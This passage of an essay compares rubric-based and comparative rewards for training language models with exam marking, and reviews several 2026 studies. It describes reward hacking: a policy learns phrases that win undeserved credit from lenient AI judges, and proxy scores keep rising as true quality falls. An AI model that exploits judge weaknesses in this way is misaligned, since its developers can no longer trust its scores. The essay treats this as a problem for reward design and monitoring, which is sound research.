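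The method has a weakness that would matter more at the frontier. It rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between two stored answers while keeping the old rubric's order. If the old rubric scored the worse answer higher, the model is rewarded for making that error larger. If all eight rewards were identical, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, so the model can earn a reward for exaggerating an arbitrary difference. This can't have happened too often, because the new rubrics also helped a judge choose better answers on an independent test, scoring 49.2 compared with 46.0 for the fixed schedule.

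*MetaRubric* is more cautious and revises only the wording of criteria. It aims to stop AI judges from giving credit for things an answer doesn't contain. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. Two AI judges still gave credit in 82% and 70% of the cases they had credited before. One remedy is to reword a vague criterion, such as "considers the patient's location", so that it requires the answer to ask for the location. The method accepts a revision only if it keeps the original requirement and brings the judge closer to reference judgements on held-out cases.

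The method also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often misses, but never enough for a desirable criterion to outweigh an essential one. Policies trained this way scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher in accuracy on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, than policies trained with a fixed judge. The revised wording probably accounts for only part of this gain, because the method also changes the prompts and the way judges give credit.

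Checking a revision on held-out cases is the same safeguard as scoring stored essays with a draft mark scheme. But because this method keeps the original requirements, it can repair a criterion that judges misread but can't add one that the rubric's writers never thought of. AI models may not be good at supplying these missing criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, for instance because the worse one is longer or better formatted. Judges using rubrics written by AI models agreed with the human preference about 58% of the time, and human-written rubrics raised this by 27 percentage points. However, human preferences are a weaker standard if the model being trained can draw on knowledge that these people lack.

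### Comparing answers with each other

Comparative judgement suits this kind of training because GRPO already compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The case for it is the same as in essay marking. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well models generate hypotheses, found that 95% to 98% of rubric ratings in scientific fields were at least 4 out of 5, but judges could still rank the models by comparing their work.

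*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is especially useful because it separates the effects of comparing stories and changing the criteria. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote several stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the same model compared every pair on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight. They also trained with ordinary scores instead of comparisons, and with all the criteria from the start.

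| Reward | Stories that beat the untrained model's | Gain on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, all criteria at once | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Comparisons, all criteria at once | 69.6% | – |
| Scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparing answers accounted for most of the improvement in stories but very little of it in medical advice, where adding the criteria gradually mattered more. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to how easy the criteria are to check. A judge can tell from one answer whether it lists a treatment's side effects, but can judge a plot better by comparing it with another story's. An AI judge produced the figures in the table, but three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

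The policy improved even though its judge wrote no better than the policy did at the start. This supports the idea that recognising good work is easier than producing it. But the trained policy's stories beat those of a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family only 28% of the time, so the judge never had to assess writing much better than existing models can produce.

Comparing every pair of eight answers takes 28 comparisons. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 14 with a seeded tournament. One answer, which the model being trained writes without random variation, serves as an anchor. Comparing the other seven with it produces a provisional ranking, and a knockout tournament then pairs the strongest with the weakest so that good answers don't eliminate each other early. In a test on travel planning, this method achieved a win rate of 32.5% against reference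 plans, close to the 32.9% achieved by comparing every pair.

In the main experiment, the tournament reached 41.8%, while GRPO with ordinary scores reached 16.4%. But the tournament's judge also received the policy's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge received only the final answers. Some of the gain may come from this extra information.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to long research reports. Its best tournament scored 55.1, compared with 50.6 for comparing every pair and 50.7 for the best method that scored each report separately. But the results fluctuated with the number of repeats. With groups of four reports, repeating the tournament three times gave 46.0 and eight times gave 55.1, so the study is weak evidence that tournaments beat the alternatives.

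Comparison can also make random judgments look like real differences in quality, a problem examiners know from adaptive pairing. *ArenaRL* turns ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1, so the top answer in a group of eight always has an advantage of +1.53, even if all eight are practically identical. An unbeaten answer is not a problem, since the method needs only its rank. *Open Rubric System* (2026) partly addresses the problem of false differences by presenting each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the judge's preference changes.

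The choice of opponent also matters when answers are compared in pairs. *QUEST* (2026) first scored research reports one by one, and about half got close to full marks. It then compared each report with one by a stronger model, but the policy lost nearly every time, so the results were just as uninformative. Comparing the policy's answers with an expert's would have the same problem if the policy always won. Other answers from the same policy are usually better opponents because a comparison, like a test item, is most informative when the chance of success is even.

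### Overrides and open-ended scales

None of these methods lets a judge raise a reward for a quality that the rubric omits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest by having the judge give a single score for the whole list of criteria. This recovered over a third of the lost appropriateness, while changing the criteria's weights recovered none. But the judge still worked from a fixed list, and the score had a maximum.

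Researchers have done more to stop good qualities from offsetting a serious failure. The same study adds a "failure clause" to each group of criteria, which removes all credit for the group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer slightly raised the ordinary reward but lowered the reward with these clauses by 5.8 points out of 100. The clauses mattered less in training, where appropriateness was 36.8 with them and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

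AI training already uses scales without a top mark. A scalar reward model, which developers train on people's choices between answers, typically gives each answer a number with no fixed maximum. But an open-ended scale helps little if the judge can't tell which work belongs at the top, and three such models chose the better answer in RubricBench's difficult pairs only 47% to 50% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

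### Where the analogy breaks

A lenient criterion gives an exam candidate a few undeserved marks, usually only once. In training it also affects later answers, because the policy produces thousands of answers and shifts towards whatever scored well. Suppose 1% of its answers contain a phrase that wins undeserved credit. With 64 prompts per step and eight answers to each, about five answers in each step will be rewarded too highly, and the phrase will become more common.

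*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the result over a whole training run in medicine. The researchers tested the policy on a benchmark outside its training data, using a proxy score and a more trusted "gold" score. Both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. Motwani and colleagues found that even a sensible criterion eventually stops improving the work. When they trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on it, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps. Exam boards have a milder version of this problem, because teachers learn over years what earns marks and coach their pupils accordingly. A rubric's success in one exam is therefore weak evidence that it will hold up under training.

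Examiners can also refer a difficult script to someone more expert. But when the model being trained is at the frontier, there may be no such person, and checking facts doesn't settle disputes about judgement. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the results of training depend mainly on how accurate the reward is among the best answers, which is where the judges are least reliable.

In other respects, training is easier than examining. GRPO only compares the answers in a group with each other, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, whereas certification needs a standard that stays the same from year to year. Training therefore avoids some of the main objections to comparative judgement in exams, such as the difficulty of setting a pass mark and handling appeals. The drawback is that relative rewards don't measure progress. Yang and colleagues warn that a tournament reward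 can't show whether a policy is improving, because its opponents change too. Similarly, if all eight answers in a group are dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets the highest reward.

The protocol for exam overrides lets examiners only raise marks, because candidates relied on the published rubric. Training an AI policy involves no such commitment, so a developer can also lower rewards, change the rubric partway through or keep some criteria secret.

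### A combined procedure

These differences suggest using the rubric to set a minimum standard and comparisons to rank the answers that meet it. The whole procedure appears to be untested, but researchers have tried several of its parts.

1. Experts write a short list of essentials and serious faults. An answer that misses an essential or commits a serious fault gets a reward of 0, whatever its other merits. Researchers have already used such gates. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, gives no reward to an answer that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.
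2. A judge compares the remaining answers in both orders and asks which is better overall. Each gets a reward of 1 plus the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Training on comparisons is tested, but placing them above a gate of this kind is an inference.
3. The developer also scores the answers on a fuller rubric, without using that score as a reward. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference alone doesn't show which criteria an answer met. Answers that win most comparisons but score badly on the rubric, or the reverse, go to reviewers, along with a random sample of the rest. As in the exam protocol, the reviewers judge without knowing the scores and give a written reason for any override. This step is an inference.
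4. If the reviewers keep finding the same problem, the developer revises the minimum standard or the judge's instructions, but first tests the change on stored answers whose order is well established. MetaRubric tested a check of this kind for rewording criteria. Using it to add new ones is an inference.
5. Throughout training, the developer tracks results that never enter the reward, such as factual checks, planted errors, a judge from another model family and blind comparisons by specialists. If these get worse while the reward rises, the developer returns to an earlier version of the policy. Studies have shown that such checks can reveal the decline, but the rule for going back is an inference.

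Suppose two of eight answers fail the minimum standard and get a reward of 0, while the other six, ranked from best to worst, get 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1. The average is 1.125. Motwani and colleagues use a version of GRPO that subtracts the average without dividing by the spread, so the best answer has an advantage of +0.875, the weakest acceptable one −0.125 and the failures −1.125. Not dividing also keeps small differences small, so a group of near-identical answers with mostly tied comparisons hardly changes the policy. If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero, and the developer has to use ordinary rubric points until some answers pass.

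The outside checks can also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who tries many versions of a policy and always keeps the one with the best outside results gradually selects for those results too, so some checks should stay unused until the final decision. That decision also needs a fixed standard. Specialists could compare the policy's answers with a stored set of expert answers, which would serve the same purpose as anchor scripts in an exam.
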